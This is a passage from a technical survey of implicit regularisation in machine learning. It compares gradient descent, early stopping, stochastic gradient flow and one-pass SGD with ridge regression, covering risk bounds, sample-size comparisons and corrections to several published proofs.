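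Wu and colleagues replace the logistic loss with the exponential loss, which has the same tail, and work with the logarithm of the training loss. Taking the logarithm relabels time and penalty but leaves both curves unchanged. In the new time $\tau$, gradient flow has first coordinate $\gamma\tau$ and second coordinate close to $\ln(1+\gamma_2^2\tau)/\gamma_2$. The regularised solution with relabelled penalty $1/\tau$ has the same first coordinate, but its second is lower by about $\ln\ln(\gamma_2^2\tau)/\gamma_2$. Changing the penalty to match the second coordinate would create a much larger gap in the first. For any choice of $\lambda(t)$, the distance between gradient flow and the regularised solution grows at least in proportion to $\ln\ln\|w_t\|$.

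The two paths diverge so slowly that they do not separate by much in practice. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.5$, the gradient flow solution on the exponential loss has length 30 at $t = 10^{12}$, and the nearest regularised solution is 0.96 away. The gap reaches 4.9 only when the vectors have length 3.6 million, at a time $t$ with about 1.4 million digits.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that for separable data the distance always tends to either zero or infinity, and that some geometric property of the data, perhaps the support-vector condition, determines which. The conjecture still appears to be open. Xiao and Jia study gradient descent on separable data in detail but do not compare it with the regularisation path.

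In problems with many more features than examples, often every example is a support vector, so the condition holds. The two paths are therefore most likely to merge in heavily overparameterised problems, but their common limit can be a poor model there.

### Why the limit can be a bad model

Wu and colleagues assume that the features are normally distributed and that the labels follow a logistic model with true parameters $w^*$. The interesting case has noisy labels and at least as many feature directions as examples, so some classifier always fits the training data perfectly, but none is perfect on new data. They measure the logistic risk (the expected loss on a new example) and the calibration error (the mean squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities of a label).

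As $w$ grows along a fixed direction, the predicted probability of nearly every input tends to 0 or 1. Consider an input whose label is $+1$ with probability 0.7. The best possible expected loss on it is 0.61, but a model that gives it a score of 10 has an expected loss of 3.0, and the loss keeps growing in proportion to the score. The squared difference between the predicted probability and 0.7 tends to at least 0.09. Averaging over inputs, Wu and colleagues prove that if the length of $w$ goes to infinity and its direction converges, the logistic risk goes to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant that depends on how noisy the labels are. The theorem uses only these two conditions, so it applies both to gradient descent and to regularised solutions as the penalty vanishes.

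Stopping early avoids this. For the proof, Wu and colleagues pick a comparison vector $u$ that keeps only the $k$ directions of $w^*$ that contribute most to the score. They stop at the first step where the training loss falls to that of $u$. One step earlier the loss was still higher, and descent had been moving closer to $u$ throughout, so the iterate cannot be much longer than $2\|u\|$. Since training and population loss differ little among short vectors, its risk is low too. The excess logistic risk is at most a constant times

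$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{1,\ \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\|u\|^2\}\,\ln^2(n/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; (\text{variance of the score carried by the omitted directions}),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ their total variance and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. Keeping more directions raises the first term and lowers the second. If $k$ grows slowly enough with $n$, both go to zero, even when $w^*$ itself has infinite length. Early-stopped gradient descent is therefore consistent and calibrated for every problem of this kind. When $w^*$ has finite length, a later stopping time gives a faster rate. With $d$ independent features of unit variance, for instance, the bound improves from about $\sqrt{d/n}$ to about $d/n$, up to logarithms. Wu and colleagues do not think either bound captures the true trade-off between bias and variance.

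Early stopping helps on a problem with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, where the feature variances fall as $1/i^2$ and only the first 100 coordinates of $w^*$ are nonzero. The excess logistic risk and the excess classification error are both small at a suitable stopping time, and both rise once gradient descent begins to fit all the training labels.

### How many examples each method needs

The infinite risk comes from the length of the vector, but rescaling the limit may not be enough to repair it. Zero-one error, the probability of misclassifying a new example, does not depend on length. Wu and colleagues show that interpolating classifiers, meaning those that fit every training label, can need far more data even by this measure.

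Their theorem assumes that the number of feature directions $d$ is of order $n\ln n$ and that the true score depends on only a few of them. Because the labels are noisy, any classifier that uses only these signal directions gets a constant fraction of the training examples clearly wrong. An interpolator must use the other directions to correct these mistakes. Those directions then make up about $n/d$ of its squared length, measured with all features rescaled to unit variance. The resulting tilt away from the best classifier reduces accuracy on new data.

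The published theorem states that every interpolator has excess error of at least order $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. However, the last step of its proof incorrectly bounds $1 - 1/\sqrt{1+x}$ from below by a multiple of $\sqrt x$, when for small $x$ the expression is only about $x/2$. The corrected argument gives a lower bound of order $1/\ln n$. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) proves a bound of the same order for a related model, without assuming that the signal is confined to a few directions.

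Even under the weaker bound, the required sample size grows exponentially with one over the target error. At a rate of $1/\ln n$, halving the excess error requires squaring the number of examples. For early-stopped descent, the excess logistic risk falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms, if $w^*$ and the total feature variance stay bounded. Wu and colleagues bound the excess zero-one error by a constant times the square root of the excess logistic risk, so halving that bound takes about 16 times as many examples.

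Buna and colleagues go further and show that early stopping can attain the minimax rate. In their model each class is normally distributed around its own centre, and some labels are flipped at random. They stop at the first iterate whose norm is at least four times that of $w^*$, the vector of the best classifier. If the feature variances decay like $i^{-2a}$ with $a > 1/2$, the excess zero-one error is of the minimax order $n^{-2a/(2a+1)}$. In their experiments the error of the stopped iterate followed the predicted rates closely.

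The guarantee extends beyond gradient descent, since the proof requires only a vector that is at most slightly longer than $4\|w^*\|$ and whose training loss is no higher than that of the vector with the lowest population loss. The l2-regularised solution of length $4\|w^*\|$ meets both conditions, because the vector with the lowest population loss is at most $2\|w^*\|$ long. In this model, a well-chosen penalty therefore does as well as early stopping, up to constants.

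Interpolation isn't always harmful, since in several high-dimensional settings the maximum-margin classifier predicts well despite fitting noisy labels. Wu and colleagues point out that their results do not conflict with this. But their lower bound covers all interpolators, and they conjecture that the maximum-margin classifier does worse than the bound suggests, with an excess error that stays above a constant, especially when the feature variances decay fast.

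All the stopping times in these theorems depend on the unknown true parameter $w^*$. Wu and colleagues compare the training loss with that of $w^*$ or a truncated version of it, and Buna and colleagues need the length of $w^*$, so the theorems are best read as guarantees for an optimally tuned stopping time. Someone with real data would have to choose the stopping time another way, such as by checking performance on held-out examples. According to Buna and colleagues, stopping rules that use only the data are best understood for regression, where the loss used in training is also the measure of success. Classification is harder because training lowers the logistic loss while the aim is to make few mistakes.

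## Stochastic gradient flow: adding SGD's noise

The guarantees so far apply to methods that compute the gradient over the whole training set at every step. In a 2020 paper, Ali and colleagues asked how much of the link with ridge regression remains when each step uses only a few examples. They returned to least squares and replaced gradient flow with a differential equation that includes mini-batch noise.

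### From mini-batches to a noisy flow

Suppose each step of SGD draws $m$ examples at random, with replacement, and follows the average of their gradients. Write $r_i = y_i - x_i^T\beta$ for the residual of example $i$. The error that this adds to a gradient descent step has covariance $\epsilon^2 C(\beta)/m$, where

$$C(\beta) = \frac1n\sum_i r_i^2\,x_ix_i^T - gg^T, \qquad g = \frac1n\sum_i r_ix_i .$$

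$C(\beta)$ is the covariance of the gradient on one randomly chosen example.

The usual continuous-time model of noise is Brownian motion $W(t)$, a random path whose displacement over any time interval of length $h$ is normal with variance $h$ in each direction and independent of everything before. One SGD step takes time $\epsilon$, so multiplying Brownian motion by the square root of a matrix $Q$ adds noise of covariance $\epsilon Q$ per step. This matches SGD if $Q = (\epsilon/m)\,C(\beta)$. The result is the stochastic gradient flow of Ali and colleagues:

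$$d\beta = \frac1n X^T(y - X\beta)\,dt + \left(\frac{\epsilon}{m}\,C(\beta)\right)^{1/2}dW .$$

*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) derives equations of this kind for general losses.

Stochastic gradient flow models SGD at one particular small step size, because the step size $\epsilon$ is still in the equation. If $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the noise disappears. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (2021) notes that SGD then converges to ordinary gradient flow over any finite time interval. Stochastic gradient flow is therefore not a limit of SGD in the way that gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent.

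### The average run is gradient descent

The gradient of the squared loss is linear in $\beta$, so the average of the gradients at several points is the gradient at their average. Therefore, if SGD averaged over all choices of mini-batches agrees with gradient descent after $k$ steps, it also agrees after $k+1$ steps. Both start at zero, so the averaged SGD path is exactly the gradient descent path for any step size.

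This fails for other losses. In logistic regression with a single example $x = y = 1$, the gradient has size $1/(1+e^w)$. If half the runs have reached $w=0$ and the other half $w=4$, the average gradient has size 0.26, but the gradient at the average point $w=2$ has size 0.12.

The squared loss also makes the covariances match. Since $C(\beta)$ is quadratic in $\beta$, its average over runs depends only on the mean and covariance of $\beta$. Ali and colleagues use this to show that simulating the flow in steps of $\epsilon$, with normal noise, gives the same mean and covariance as SGD at every step. The estimation and out-of-sample risks depend only on the mean and covariance, so they match too. Any difference in risk between SGD and the continuous flow therefore comes from replacing continuous time with steps.

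The equation has the solution

$$\hat\beta^{\text{sgf}}(t) = \hat\beta^{\text{gf}}(t) + \int_0^t e^{-(t-\tau)\hat\Sigma}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{m}\,C(\beta(\tau))\right)^{1/2}dW(\tau).$$

The integral sums the random noise, and noise along the eigenvector $v_i$ decays at rate $s_i$. The noise has mean zero, so stochastic gradient flow has the same bias as gradient flow but more variance.

The noise therefore cannot reduce the risk on average. Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, prove this for any convex population risk, even if the new data and the training data have different distributions. It holds because the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average point, which here lies on the gradient flow path. The same argument applies to SGD with replacement, with gradient descent in place of the flow. So in least squares,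 any resemblance between SGD and ridge regression comes from the underlying gradient descent.

### Why the noise must depend on the current point

Some earlier work simplified the equation by replacing $C(\beta)$ with the constant matrix $\hat\Sigma$. Ali and colleagues use a one-variable example to show what can go wrong. Every outcome is zero, so the training loss is $\frac{s}{2}\beta^2$, where $s$ is the average of $x_i^2$. Each SGD step multiplies $\beta$ by one minus $\epsilon$ times the batch average of $x_i^2$, so with small steps $\beta$ converges to zero.

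In this example, the noise is proportional to $\beta$, and stochastic gradient flow becomes

$$d\beta = -s\beta\,dt + \theta\beta\,dW, \qquad \theta^2 = \frac{\epsilon}{m}\,\mathrm{Var}(x^2).$$

(The published formula has $s$ in place of $\mathrm{Var}(x^2)$, which does not affect the conclusion.) This is geometric Brownian motion, familiar as a model of stock prices. The average of $\beta^2$ changes like $e^{-(2s-\theta^2)t}$, so the process dies out if $\theta^2 < 2s$. With constant noise the equation is

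$$d\beta = -s\beta\,dt + \sqrt{\epsilon s/m}\;dW,$$

an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which keeps fluctuating around zero with variance $\epsilon/(2m)$.

Suppose $s = 1$, $\mathrm{Var}(x^2) = 2$ (as for normal features), the step size is 0.1, each batch has one example, and $\beta$ starts at 1. After 50 steps ($t = 5$), the average of $\beta^2$ is 0.00009 for SGD, 0.00012 for the flow with state-dependent noise and 0.05 for the flow with constant noise.

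The constant is wrong here because it corresponds to residuals of typical size 1, whereas the residuals shrink to zero. When no model fits the data exactly, SGD keeps fluctuating, and constant noise of the right size can describe the fluctuations well. Perko (2025), in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*, sets the constant to the noise covariance at the minimum, which is zero in this example, so the error disappears.

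Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also require the added noise to span the same space as SGD's own noise. SGD on a finite data set moves only within the span of the feature vectors. Equal noise in all directions would also move the coefficients in directions that don't affect the training loss, where no gradient corrects them, and the flow would lose its link with the minimum-norm solution. The matrix $C(\beta)$ avoids this problem.

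### The risk compared with ridge regression

For the risk bound, Ali and colleagues again assume fixed features and a linear model with noise. The risk of stochastic gradient flow is that of gradient flow plus the variance from mini-batching. To bound the extra variance, they use the fact that SGD's noise is strong when the residuals are large, so the training loss controls its strength. They bound the expected training loss by a decaying part and a floor, $we^{-ut} + v$, and add up the kicks, allowing for how much each has faded by time $t$. This gives

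$$\text{Risk}\left(\hat\beta^{\text{sgf}}(t)\right) - \text{Risk}\left(\hat\beta^{\text{ridge}}(1/t)\right) \le 0.6862\,\text{Var}\left(\hat\beta^{\text{ridge}}(1/t)\right) + \epsilon\,\frac nm\sum_i \mathbb{E}\,\nu_i(t),$$

$$\nu_i(t) = \frac{w s_i}{s_i - u/2}\left(e^{-ut} - e^{-2ts_i}\right) + v\left(1 - e^{-2ts_i}\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the noise in the outcomes.

The first term of the bound comes from gradient flow itself, whose variance can be up to 1.6862 times that of ridge regression, and does not depend on mini-batching. The part of $\nu_i$ with $w$ is zero at the start, grows as SGD's noise accumulates, and vanishes as the training loss falls. The part with $v$ grows towards a nonzero limit, because the gradients on individual examples are still nonzero near the least-squares solution. If the model can fit the training data exactly, those gradients vanish at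 the solution, so $v = 0$ and the limit is zero.

The published constants need two corrections. The formula for $v$ leaves out the lowest achievable training loss, so when the model cannot fit the data exactly and the steps are small enough, the claimed bound on the training loss already fails at $t=0$. The proof also uses noise of strength $\epsilon^2/m$ instead of the flow's $\epsilon/m$, which affects the constants and the condition on the step size. With both corrected, the bound has the same form and its three terms have the same meaning.

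The bound is also loose in two ways. First, its rate $u$ is at most the smallest nonzero eigenvalue divided by $n$. Under gradient flow, the training loss approaches its minimum at least $2n$ times as fast, so the transient in the bound lasts far too long. Second, the factor $n$ in front of the sum, which comes from an inequality between traces, makes the bound about $n$ times too large if all residuals are about the same size.

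The constant-noise equation gives a better sense of scale, because its extra risk has an exact formula:

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2m}\sum_i\left(1 - e^{-2ts_i}\right).$$

In the example with eigenvalues 1, 0.18 and 0.01, this comes to $1.08\,\epsilon/m$ at $t = 10$. If the outcomes have noise variance 1, the variance of gradient flow at that time is $5.78/n$. Mini-batching therefore increases the variance by a fraction $0.19\,\epsilon n/m$, where $\epsilon n/m$ is the time that one pass over the data covers. The variance rises by 19% if SGD takes ten passes to reach $t = 10$, and by 2% if it takes a hundred.

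Both this formula and the prefactor in the general bound depend on the step size and the batch size only through $\epsilon/m$. Doubling the two sizes together leaves the noise about the same, which agrees with a rule of thumb practitioners use when increasing the batch size.

Ali and colleagues prove an analogous bound for the coefficients:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\beta^{\text{sgf}}(t) - \hat\beta^{\text{ridge}}(1/t)\|^2 \le 0.0891\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\beta^{\text{ridge}}(1/t)\|^2 + \epsilon\,\frac nm\sum_i\mathbb{E}\,\nu_i(t).$$

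The number 0.0891 is the square of 0.2985, the largest relative distance between gradient flow and ridge regression. The two terms add because the mini-batch noise averages to zero around the gradient flow path.

### An experiment with very small steps

Ali and colleagues tested the bounds on 100 observations of 500 normal features with pairwise correlations of 0.5. They used batches of 20 and a step size of 0.00022548, the value given by their theorem. They calculated SGD's risk from exact formulas for its mean and covariance, so the result does not depend on particular runs.

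Over the whole path, the risk of SGD was at most 1.72 times that of ridge regression with $\lambda = 1/t$, and the theoretical bound was at most 2.56 times the ridge risk. When each method stopped at the time that balanced its bias and variance, the ratio of the risks was 1.0032. Ali and colleagues conclude that SGD offers a good trade-off between computation and accuracy.

Steps this small leave SGD with very little noise, which limits how much can be concluded from the last number. SGD needs about 4,435 steps to reach $t=1$, or 887 passes over the data, since each step uses a fifth of it. The largest eigenvalue of the true feature covariance is about 250, so ordinary gradient descent should be stable with steps of around 1/250 and reach $t=1$ in roughly 250 passes. In this experiment, SGD therefore saves time only relative to gradient descent with the same small steps. Ali and colleagues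 report that the differences between the methods are more pronounced with larger steps and smaller batches.

The theory also gives no bound for prediction at new inputs, only for estimation risk and prediction at the training inputs. It relies on the squared loss, although Ali and colleagues say that a less sharp version holds for some other convex losses. They did not prove that stochastic gradient flow stays close to SGD, and left this for future work.

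### When the equation describes SGD

How closely stochastic gradient flow matches SGD depends on the quantity compared. Perko shows that its error in the expected loss after a fixed time is proportional to the step size. The error of plain gradient flow is too, so adding noise does not improve the order of accuracy. In the one-variable example with a step size of 0.01, the average of $\beta^2$ at $t=1$ is 0.1367 for SGD, 0.1381 for stochastic gradient flow and 0.1353 for gradient flow, so the two flows have errors of about the same size in opposite directions.

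The reason is that stochastic gradient flow accounts for the noise but not for SGD's finite steps, which make it descend slightly faster. Adding $-\frac{\epsilon}{2}H\nabla L$ to the drift, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss $L$, corrects this and makes the error proportional to $\epsilon^2$. In the example, the corrected equation also gives 0.1367.

Without the correction, any of the three models can be the most accurate. Perko works this out for one-pass SGD in linear regression:

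- For small batches, state-dependent noise is best, but the range depends on the features. With one exponentially distributed feature it is best for batches of fewer than 4, and with normal features it is never strictly best.
- For medium batches, constant noise is best.
- For large batches, gradient flow is best. In one example with a normal feature, this happens from a batch size of 3 at $t = 0.5$ and from 9 at $t = 2$. The threshold keeps rising with time, because a longer run spends more of its time fluctuating around the minimum, which gradient flow ignores.

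A stricter test is whether individual paths are close when the same randomness drives both. *Convergence rates and approximation results for SGD and its continuous-time counterpart* (2020) shows that the distance between SGD and gradient flow is of order $\sqrt\epsilon$. For a stochastic equation, the distance is of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ times a measure of how far the mini-batch noise is from normal. The stochastic equation is therefore clearly closer to SGD when the noise is close to normal, but may not be otherwise. Larger batches make the noise more normal. A batch size of order $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ is enough to bring the stochastic equation within order $\epsilon$ of SGD, whereas gradient flow needs one of order $1/\epsilon$.

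These results apply to small steps. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that continuous-time models underestimate SGD's fluctuations when steps are larger. For a quadratic loss with curvature $s$ and constant noise, the true long-run variance is $2/(2-\epsilon s)$ times the continuous-time value. This ratio is 1.05 at $\epsilon s = 0.1$ and 2 at $\epsilon s = 1$. It goes to infinity as $\epsilon s$ approaches 2, where SGD diverges but the continuous-time model does not.

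High-dimensional problems are an exception. Paquette and colleagues study SGD with batches of one on least-squares problems where both the number of examples and the number of features are large. They compare it with a stochastic equation whose noise covariance is proportional to the training loss times the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Under assumptions that hold for normal features, among others, the training loss and population risk of a single SGD run stay close to those of the equation over any fixed number of passes, even when the steps are not small. *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (Paquette, Paquette and colleagues, 2022) proves the same closeness for every quadratic function of the coefficients.

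These theorems cover much of what Ali and colleagues left unproved, though for a slightly different equation and random-looking data. They also agree with the earlier interpretation of the noise terms. With a constant step size, the long-run excess risk of SGD over gradient flow is proportional to the step size times the remaining training loss, and zero when the model fits the data exactly.

For neural networks the evidence is mostly experimental. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, point out that the formal justification for this model covers only tiny learning rates (step sizes). They introduce a simulation method, SVAG, that provably converges to the stochastic equation, so that one can compare the equation with actual training. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) applies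 the method to Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts its step sizes, and finds that the simulation stays close to real training of an image classifier.

### Shuffling and finite steps

In practice, people rarely draw examples with replacement. They shuffle the data and use every example once before reusing any, and one such pass is an epoch. Shuffling changes both the noise and the average path. Suppose two examples both have outcome zero, with $x^2$ equal to 1 for one and 3 for the other, and SGD starts at $\beta = 1$ with step size 0.1 and batches of one. With replacement, two steps lead to 0.81, 0.63, 0.63 or 0.49 with equal probability, and the average is 0.64, exactly as for gradient descent. With shuffling, every run ends the epoch at 0.63, so the noise has cancelled by then, but the average differs from gradient descent's 0.64.

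Stochastic gradient flow cannot reproduce this cancellation, because the increments of Brownian motion are independent of its past. *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement* (2025) proposes a different driving noise for runs of several epochs. Perko develops the same idea by reusing one Brownian path in every epoch, possibly with its increments reordered, but has not yet proved how closely the resulting equation follows SGD.

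Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study the average path of shuffled SGD instead. If there are $K$ batches per epoch and $L_k$ is the loss on batch $k$, the average iterate after one epoch stays close to gradient flow on the modified loss

$$L(\beta) + \frac{\epsilon}{4K}\sum_{k=1}^K\|\nabla L_k(\beta)\|^2 .$$

In the example with two data points, gradient flow reaches 0.670 after one epoch on the plain loss and 0.638 on the modified loss, which is much closer to the true value of 0.63.

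This implicit regularisation penalises the size of the gradients, not the length of the parameter vector. For least squares with batches of one, the gradient on example $i$ has squared length $r_i^2\|x_i\|^2$, so the modified loss is a least-squares loss that weights example $i$ by $1 + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\|x_i\|^2$. Examples with long feature vectors count slightly more. Unlike a ridge penalty, this weighting does not pull the coefficients towards zero. If the model can fit the data exactly, the modified loss has the same minimisers as the original.

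The penalty may matter more for neural networks. Smith and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a small learning rate. Explicitly adding the penalty raised the classifier's test accuracy. The best penalty strength was $1/64$, the same as the best learning rate without the penalty.

They also tested whether the noise in the stochastic equation could explain the benefit of SGD by taking 16 consecutive small gradient steps on each batch instead of one large step. To first order in the learning rate, both procedures correspond to the same stochastic equation, but the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8% with the small steps. This suggests that finite steps matter more than the noise, at least for this network.

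The modified loss holds only in a narrow range, because its derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches per epoch is small. With batches of 32 from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a learning rate of $1/64$, that product is about 24. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme and that higher-order terms may matter at practical learning rates.

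## One pass of SGD against ridge and gradient descent

When SGD for least squares reuses the same training examples, its average path is gradient descent on the training loss. One-pass SGD uses a new example at each step, so its average path is gradient descent on the population loss. That path depends on the true feature covariance $\Sigma$ rather than the sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$, so it cannot be computed exactly from a finite data set.

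A single pass limits how long SGD can run, whereas gradient descent can keep iterating on the same data. On one example with features $x$, the squared loss has curvature $\|x\|^2$, and a step size above $2/\|x\|^2$ increases the error on that example. The average of $\|x\|^2$ is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, the total variance of the features, so theorems about one-pass SGD usually cap the step size at $1/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ or a fraction of it. The elapsed time after $n$ examples is then at most $n/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$. For example, if the total variance is 1 and there are 10,000 examples, a direction with eigenvalue 0.00001 only reaches $ts = 0.1$ by the last example, when SGD has recovered less than 10% of the coefficient.

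Smaller steps would not bring SGD closer to a smooth flow either, because with the number of steps fixed they just mean stopping earlier.

### A weighted average that equals ridge regression

*Iterate averaging as regularization for stochastic gradient descent* (Neu and Rosasco, 2018) shows that a weighted average of one-pass SGD iterates exactly matches ridge regression in expectation if the weights decline geometrically from the first iterate to the last.

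With one feature, let $\mu$ be the average of $x^2$ and $b$ the coefficient with the lowest population loss. SGD with step size $\epsilon$ repeats

$$\beta_k = \beta_{k-1} + \epsilon\,x_k(y_k - x_k\beta_{k-1}).$$

The new example is independent of $\beta_{k-1}$, so on average each step closes a fraction $\epsilon\mu$ of the gap to $b$. From a zero start this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\beta_k = \left(1 - (1-\epsilon\mu)^k\right)b .$$

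Now choose a number $q$ between 0 and 1 and give iterate $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ the weight $q(1-q)^k$. These weights sum to 1, and a geometric series gives the average:

$$\sum_{k\ge0} q(1-q)^k\,\mathbb{E}\,\beta_k = \left(1 - \frac{q}{q + (1-q)\epsilon\mu}\right)b = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\,b, \qquad \lambda = \frac{q}{\epsilon(1-q)} .$$

This is the ridge shrinkage factor. The weights do not depend on $\mu$, so with many features the same weights give the ridge factor along every eigenvector of $\Sigma$, which no single stopping time can do.

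Neu and Rosasco also interpret the weights as probabilities. If SGD stops before each step with probability $q$, it ends at iterate $k$ with probability $q(1-q)^k$, and the weighted average is the expected final iterate. The mean stopping step is $(1-q)/q = 1/(\epsilon\lambda)$, so the mean elapsed time is $1/\lambda$. The matching rule $\lambda = 1/t$ is therefore exact when $t$ is the mean of such a random stopping time. Ridge regression averages early and late points of a descent path, so its shrinkage factor rises more gradually with the eigenvalue than that of gradient flow. For eigenvalue 0.18 with $\epsilon = \lambda = 0.1$, the average keeps 0.643 of the coefficient, as ridge regression does, while stopping at the mean step, 100, keeps 0.837.

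The published formula multiplies the average by an extra factor of $1/(1+\epsilon\lambda)$ because a sum in the derivation includes one term too many. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020) state the result without this factor in *Obtaining Adjustable Regularization for Free via Iterate Averaging*. They also allow the step size to change, in which case the total weight left after iterate $k$ is the product of the factors $1/(1+\lambda\epsilon_i)$ up to that point. They prove related results for accelerated SGD on linear regression and for strongly convex smooth losses. In practice, the method is useful because one stored run yields solutions for many penalties without retraining.

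But the match holds only in expectation, and the noise can be much larger than that of ridge regression. Suppose the feature always equals 1 and the outcomes have noise variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted average has the same variance as ridge regression on $1 + 2/(\epsilon\lambda)$ examples, however many examples SGD goes on to see. With $\epsilon = \lambda = 0.1$ that is 201 examples. More data doesn't reduce the variance because iterates much later than the first few hundred have almost no weight. Ridge regression on 10,000 examples would have a variance 50 times smaller. Neu and Rosasco's general bound has the same effect. Its variance term is proportional to $1/n + \epsilon\lambda/2$, while the term for SGD on the penalised loss is proportional to $1/n$. If $\lambda$ is of order $1/(\epsilon n)$, the extra term is also of order $1/n$ and does little harm.

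The exact link with ridge regression holds for an average that gives more weight to the early iterates. In practice, people usually keep the last iterate or average the later ones, so the link no longer holds and we have to compare risks directly.

### How many examples SGD needs to match ridge regression

Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems*, make this comparison for linear regression with normally distributed features and independent noise. Their SGD uses a constant step size of at most $1/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ and averages the second half of the iterates. They ask how many examples SGD needs to reach the excess risk of ridge regression on $n$ examples, up to a constant factor. The answer covers every true coefficient vector and every penalty, provided that the excess risk of ridge regression is below the noise variance.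 It is enough to have

$$n_{\text{SGD}} \ge (1+R^2)\;\kappa\;\ln\!\left(\kappa R\sqrt n\right) n, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n\,\mu_n},$$

where $R^2$ is the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise and $\mu_n$ is the $n$-th largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, or the smallest one if there are fewer than $n$ features.

Fitting the $n$-th direction takes a time of about $1/\mu_n$, and one pass provides at most $n/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$. The ratio of the first to the second is $\kappa$, which measures how far one pass falls short. With 10,000 features and 10,000 examples, $\kappa$ is 9.8 if $\mu_i = 1/i$ and about 16,000 if $\mu_i = 1/i^2$. In the second case the guarantee is nearly useless. Zou and colleagues therefore single out well-conditioned problems, in which the eigenvalues fall no faster than $1/i$, the number of features is at most a constant times $n$, and $R^2$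 is a constant. SGD then needs at most about $n\ln^2 n$ examples. If the direction of the true coefficients is also uniformly random, $n$ examples are enough.

The dependence on $\kappa$ is unavoidable in general. For example, if two features have variances 1 and 1/10,000 and all the signal is in the weaker one, SGD can recover at most about 10% of the coefficient from 1,000 examples. Least squares without a penalty does not have this problem, because its predictions do not depend on the units of a feature.

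SGD can also need far fewer examples than ridge regression. For some problems with $R^2 = 1$ and $\kappa$ close to a constant, Zou and colleagues prove that ridge regression, even with the best penalty, needs at least about $n^2/\ln^2 n$ examples to match SGD trained on $n$ examples. In these problems, the signal lies along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, and the other eigenvalues form a long flat tail.

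A rough calculation shows where the gap comes from. Suppose one feature has variance 1 and coefficient 1, and another 10,000 features have variance 0.01 and no effect on the outcome. The noise variance is 1, and there are $n = 10{,}000$ examples. Ridge regression has a squared bias of about $\lambda^2$, and fitting noise in the irrelevant features adds about $1/(n\lambda^2)$ to its excess risk. The total is lowest near $\lambda = 0.1$, where it is about 0.02. SGD run to time $t$ has a squared bias of $e^{-2t}$, and fitting noise adds about $t^2/n$. At $t=4$ its excess risk is about 0.002, and ridge regression would need dozens of times as many examples to match it. Gradient descent with early stopping would do about as well as SGD, since it has the same exponential bias.

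Experiments with 200 normal features agree with the theory. Zou and colleagues tuned SGD and ridge regression on six problems, which combined eigenvalues of $1/i$ or $1/i^2$ with three choices of true coefficients. SGD did worst when the coefficients were equal in all directions, but even then it needed only a roughly constant factor more examples than ridge regression. When the coefficients fell as $i^{-10}$, SGD needed far fewer examples than ridge regression. Zou and colleagues also prove that for one-hot data, where each example has a single nonzero feature, SGD never needs more examples than ridge regression, up to constants in the risk.

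### Neither method wins everywhere

Wu and colleagues compare risks in linear regression without requiring good conditioning. Their version of SGD halves the step size after every $n/\ln n$ examples and keeps the last iterate. Its excess risk has a bias that falls exponentially in the strong directions, as in gradient flow, and a variance of the same form as for ridge regression. The effective penalty for SGD is just one over the elapsed time, up to constants, while in the bounds for ridge regression and gradient descent it includes the sum of the weak eigenvalues divided by $n$.

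The time limit matters in the power-law class, where the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as $i^{-a}$ and a larger $r$ means a signal more concentrated in the strong directions. The best stopping time for gradient descent is about $n^{a/(1+2ar)}$, but one pass of SGD reaches a time of only about $n$. If $a \le 1+2ar$, or equivalently $r \ge (a-1)/(2a)$, SGD still achieves the minimax rate $n^{-2ar/(1+2ar)}$ up to logarithms. Otherwise SGD runs out of examples while its bias at time $t$, of order $t^{-2r}$, is still too large, and on some problems its excess risk is at least of order $n^{-2r}$, again up to logarithms.

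For $a=2$ the boundary is $r = 1/4$. At $r = 1/8$, the excess risk scales as $n^{-1/4}$ for SGD and $n^{-1/3}$ for ridge regression. Ignoring constants, SGD's excess risk is 3.2 times as large with a million examples. At $r=2$, where ridge regression saturates, the rates are $n^{-8/9}$ for SGD and $n^{-4/5}$ for ridge regression. So each method can beat the other by a power of $n$, but the better of the two is always nearly optimal in this class.

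Gradient descent achieves the minimax rate for all these problems, so it can also beat SGD by a power of $n$. One would naturally expect SGD never to beat gradient descent by a power of $n$, since gradient descent can make any number of passes over the data.

### A hard problem for gradient descent

Wu and colleagues construct a problem in which one-pass SGD has a much smaller excess risk than gradient descent for large $n$. There are $n$ examples and $d \ge n^2$ features. The first feature has variance $n^{-0.9}$ and true coefficient $n^{0.45}$, so the signal has variance 1. The other features each have variance $1/d$ and no effect on the outcome. The noise variance is at most 1 and may be zero. Gradient descent with any stable step size has an excess risk of at least order $n^{-0.2}$ at every stopping time, while one-pass SGD has an excess risk of at most order $(\ln n)/n$.

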